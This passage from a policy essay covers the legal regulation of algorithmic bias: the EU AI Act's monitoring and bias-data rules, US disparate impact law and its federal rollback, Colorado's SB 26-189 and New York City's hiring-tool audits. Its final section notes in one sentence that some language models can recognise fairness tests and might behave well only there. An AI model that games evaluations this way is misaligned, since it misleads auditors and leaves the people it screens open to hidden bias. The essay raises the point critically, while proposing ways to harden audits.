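Providers must also "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether it still complies (activeMind.legal, *Article 72*). This is the Act's main protection against distribution shift, because a test before sale cannot cover later changes.

The provider often lacks the data for this. The vendor of a sepsis alarm can count alerts, but it needs the hospital's records to learn which patients had sepsis. The article refers to data that deployers "may" provide. Even a cooperative deployer sees only some outcomes. For example, an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. The Act does not specify how many cases a provider must review, how often, or whether the review must include people whom the system did not flag.

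The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers of listed systems three months before their duties begin.

### Later dates and old systems

The Omnibus moved the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said the main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both late.

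A provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but private hiring software has no such deadline.

This exemption spares companies the expense of redoing old products, but it suits machine learning badly because even an unchanged model can get worse as the population it is used on changes. Providers may also hesitate to redesign an ageing model, because a significant change would make all of the Act's duties apply at once. It is unclear under the Act whether retraining on recent data counts as a significant change.

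### Using sensitive data to detect bias

Testing whether a model misses more disease in Black patients requires knowing which patients are Black. European data protection law forbids processing data on ethnicity, health, religion and several other "special categories" unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a developer can test for gaps between sexes or age groups under the ordinary rules. The original AI Act created an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems.

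The Omnibus extended it to deployers, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. This new Article 4a already applies. Anyone who relies on it has to meet strict conditions:

- The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be enough.
- The organisation must secure the data, limit their reuse, and allow access only to authorised people.
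- No other party may receive or access them.
- The organisation must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It must record why it needed them.

The extension matters because the deployer often has the only relevant data. A hospital that buys an X-ray model can now test it by ethnicity on its own patients, and it is on the buyer's patients that such models tend to become unfair. For organisations other than providers of high-risk systems, though, the article permits such tests but does not require them.

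Some of the safeguards make good testing harder. The ban on access by others seems to rule out giving the records to an outside auditor, though an auditor can still write the tests and let the organisation run them, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam. The rule on deletion is suited to corrections that last, but Smart Check's did not. An organisation that has deleted its data would have to collect new data, and justify that again, to find out whether the bias has returned.

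However, a file of ethnic origins could leak or be used for another purpose. The EU's data protection bodies accepted the extension in January 2026, provided it kept a narrow scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text largely reflects that position.

### The missing technical standards

The Act relies on technical standards to define "appropriate" more precisely. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers. Without such a standard, each provider must work out how to test robustness and how large a gap between groups it can defend.

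In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council said the late standards had made compliance more expensive than expected. They told the Commission to have standards or other guidance ready in time, but the duties will begin on the new dates even if the standards are late again.

Part of the difficulty is that the legal terms don't match those used in research. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) examine this mismatch in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* to help the people writing standards and benchmarks. For example, Article 15 requires consistent performance, but an engineer has to know which changes a system must withstand and how much its performance may drop. The work on standards also has gaps. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, slides from before the Omnibus, Davenport, who convenes one of the working groups, marks the rule on sensitive data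 as one that nobody was then standardising.

### Disparate impact in American law

In the United States, which has no general law like the AI Act, the main legal tool against unintended bias is the much older theory of disparate impact. The Supreme Court applied it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), ruling against a company that required a school diploma and test scores for certain jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that they were related to the work. Congress wrote the theory into federal employment law in 1991.

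Knappenberger (2026) summarises the three steps of a disparate impact claim in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. Suppose a hiring tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women.

1. The applicants show that the gap is statistically significant and that a specific practice, here the tool, caused it. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance.
2. The employer can defend the tool by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose, for instance because people with higher scores do the job better. This is difficult if the tool learned from managers' past choices, since its scores then predict whom managers like.
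3. The applicants can still win if they show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, such as a version that ignores career gaps, predicts performance equally well and advances 280 women.

The law therefore allows some differences in outcomes, but it sets no numerical limit on them, because the four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. In November 2025, the consumer finance regulator proposed removing disparate impact liability from its fair lending rules. In December, the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

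The department went further on 9 June 2026. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, issued an opinion that the employment regulator's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The office argued that disparate impact law covers only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". According to Knappenberger, it would also change each step of a claim:

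- The applicants would have to show that the practice itself caused the gap, and not some outside factor or another practice.
- The employer would only have to show that the practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Background checks and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise.
- An alternative would have to serve the employer's purpose equally well.

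The regulator, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are apparently the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, and only Congress can repeal the statute, so private claims such as the one against Workday can continue. But individual applicants rarely know that software rejected them, let alone how it treated other applicants. A federal agency can demand data that individual applicants cannot get.

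### Quotas or discrimination without a remedy

The main argument against disparate impact is that it pushes employers towards quotas. An employer cannot be sure of convincing a court that its test is necessary, so it is safest to avoid any gap that would invite a lawsuit. It may then adjust its decisions based on the racial balance of its hires, which is itself discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate" for this reason. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* reports the Justice Department's charge that the guidelines pressured employers to consider race in hiring and promotion.

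Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose (Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026)). They value the doctrine because it stops employers from excluding groups without justification. Civil rights advocates fear that workplace discrimination will become harder to prove (Hill's *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* (2026)).

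The worry about quotas has some basis, since a company that wants to avoid litigation may well hire to meet numerical targets. But an employer with a valid test can win at the second step despite a large gap. The 1991 law also forbids the crudest way to close a gap, which is to use different cut-off scores for different races.

A requirement of likely intent is particularly unsuited to machine learning. Amazon's engineers did not set out to penalise the word "women's", and nobody designed the health risk score to pass over Black patients. If the law covers only bias that was probably intended, it offers no remedy for most of the bias described in earlier sections.

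How a company describes its purpose could also decide many cases, because an alternative must serve that purpose equally well. The health score was not employment software, but it shows the problem. The version trained on chronic conditions selected more Black patients and found more of the illness, but captured less of the cost. That version is less discriminatory, and it also works better if the purpose is to find sick patients, but it fails the condition if the purpose is to predict cost. If courts accepted whatever purpose a company stated, the company could choose one that no alternative serves equally well.

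On balance, the case for keeping liability is stronger when software makes the selection. Developers can train several versions of a model and compare them, so looking for a less discriminatory one takes far less work than redesigning a human hiring process. Regulators can reduce the pressure towards quotas by asking for evidence of that search instead of a fixed ratio.

### Colorado's replacement law

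As federal agencies withdrew, some states made their own rules. In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination, which would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. The state repealed and replaced the law on 14 May 2026, before it took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027. California's rules on automated decisions under its privacy law start on the same day, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

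The new Colorado law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare or public services. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its main duties. Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. Deployers must notify people before using the system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it in plain language. The person can correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review".

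These rights would help an applicant whose file contains a mistake. They are less useful against bias, because an explanation given to one applicant cannot show a difference between groups. As the hiring experiments showed, it may also leave out race or gender even when they affected the decision.

Enforcement of SB 26-189 will probably be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies get 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. People cannot sue under SB 26-189, but they can still bring discrimination claims under other state law, where courts will divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault.

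The detailed rules were still in draft at a public hearing on 26 October 2026. The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this statement was not binding. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

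### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates, or the rates of high scores, by sex and by race. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool even if the published summary shows that it selects one group at half the rate of another.

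Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this, so an outsider cannot distinguish a company that ignores the law from one that has no such tool. An employer whose audit shows a large gap also has a reason not to publish it, since doing so could invite a disparate impact claim.

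The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### When the metric becomes the goal

Developers need a measurable target to train a model, so legal terms such as "appropriate" and "fair" have to be turned into measurements. In New York the measurement is a ratio of selection rates, and in Europe it will probably be whatever tests the standards contain. Such a measurement tends to become less informative once people aim for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

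A biased model can pass a bias test by chance, without any dishonesty by its developer. Suppose a hiring tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women in the long run, a ratio of 0.75, and an employer wants at least 0.8. In a test on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the measured ratio would reach 0.8 by chance about one time in four. If the developer builds ten equally biased versions and tests each on a new sample of that size, there is a 95% chance that at least one passes. The best of the ten would typically show a ratio of about 0.87, but its long-run ratio in use would still be 0.75. If all ten were tested on the same sample, their results would be correlated and the chance of at least one passing would be lower, but the developer would still be choosing partly on luck.

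A developer can also improve the ratio without helping the people it is meant to protect. The developer can set the tool to advance nearly everybody and leave most of the selection to a later stage that no audit covers, or can equalise only the groups in the audit. Amsterdam narrowed the gap by nationality while the gap for parents grew. Error rates can also become equal because the model gets worse for the group that had the lower rate.

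Measures of accuracy and robustness have the same weakness. The Act requires a provider to declare its system's accuracy, but the vendor of a sepsis alarm can choose the definition of sepsis that gives the highest figure. If a benchmark for distribution shift were public, developers would soon prepare for the shifts it contains, but hospitals would still encounter others. Some language models can also recognise a fairness test when asked about it, and a model that behaves well only in tests it can recognise would pass those tests despite being biased elsewhere.

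Dropping measurement would be worse, because the vague duty would depend entirely on what providers choose to report. A better remedy is to make it harder for developers to tune a tool to the test. An auditor can keep the test data secret, vary the measure from year to year and include combinations of groups that the developer did not expect. The most useful step is to repeat the test on people the tool screened after it passed. In the example above, the version that passed by luck would fail on a second sample of the same size about three times in four.
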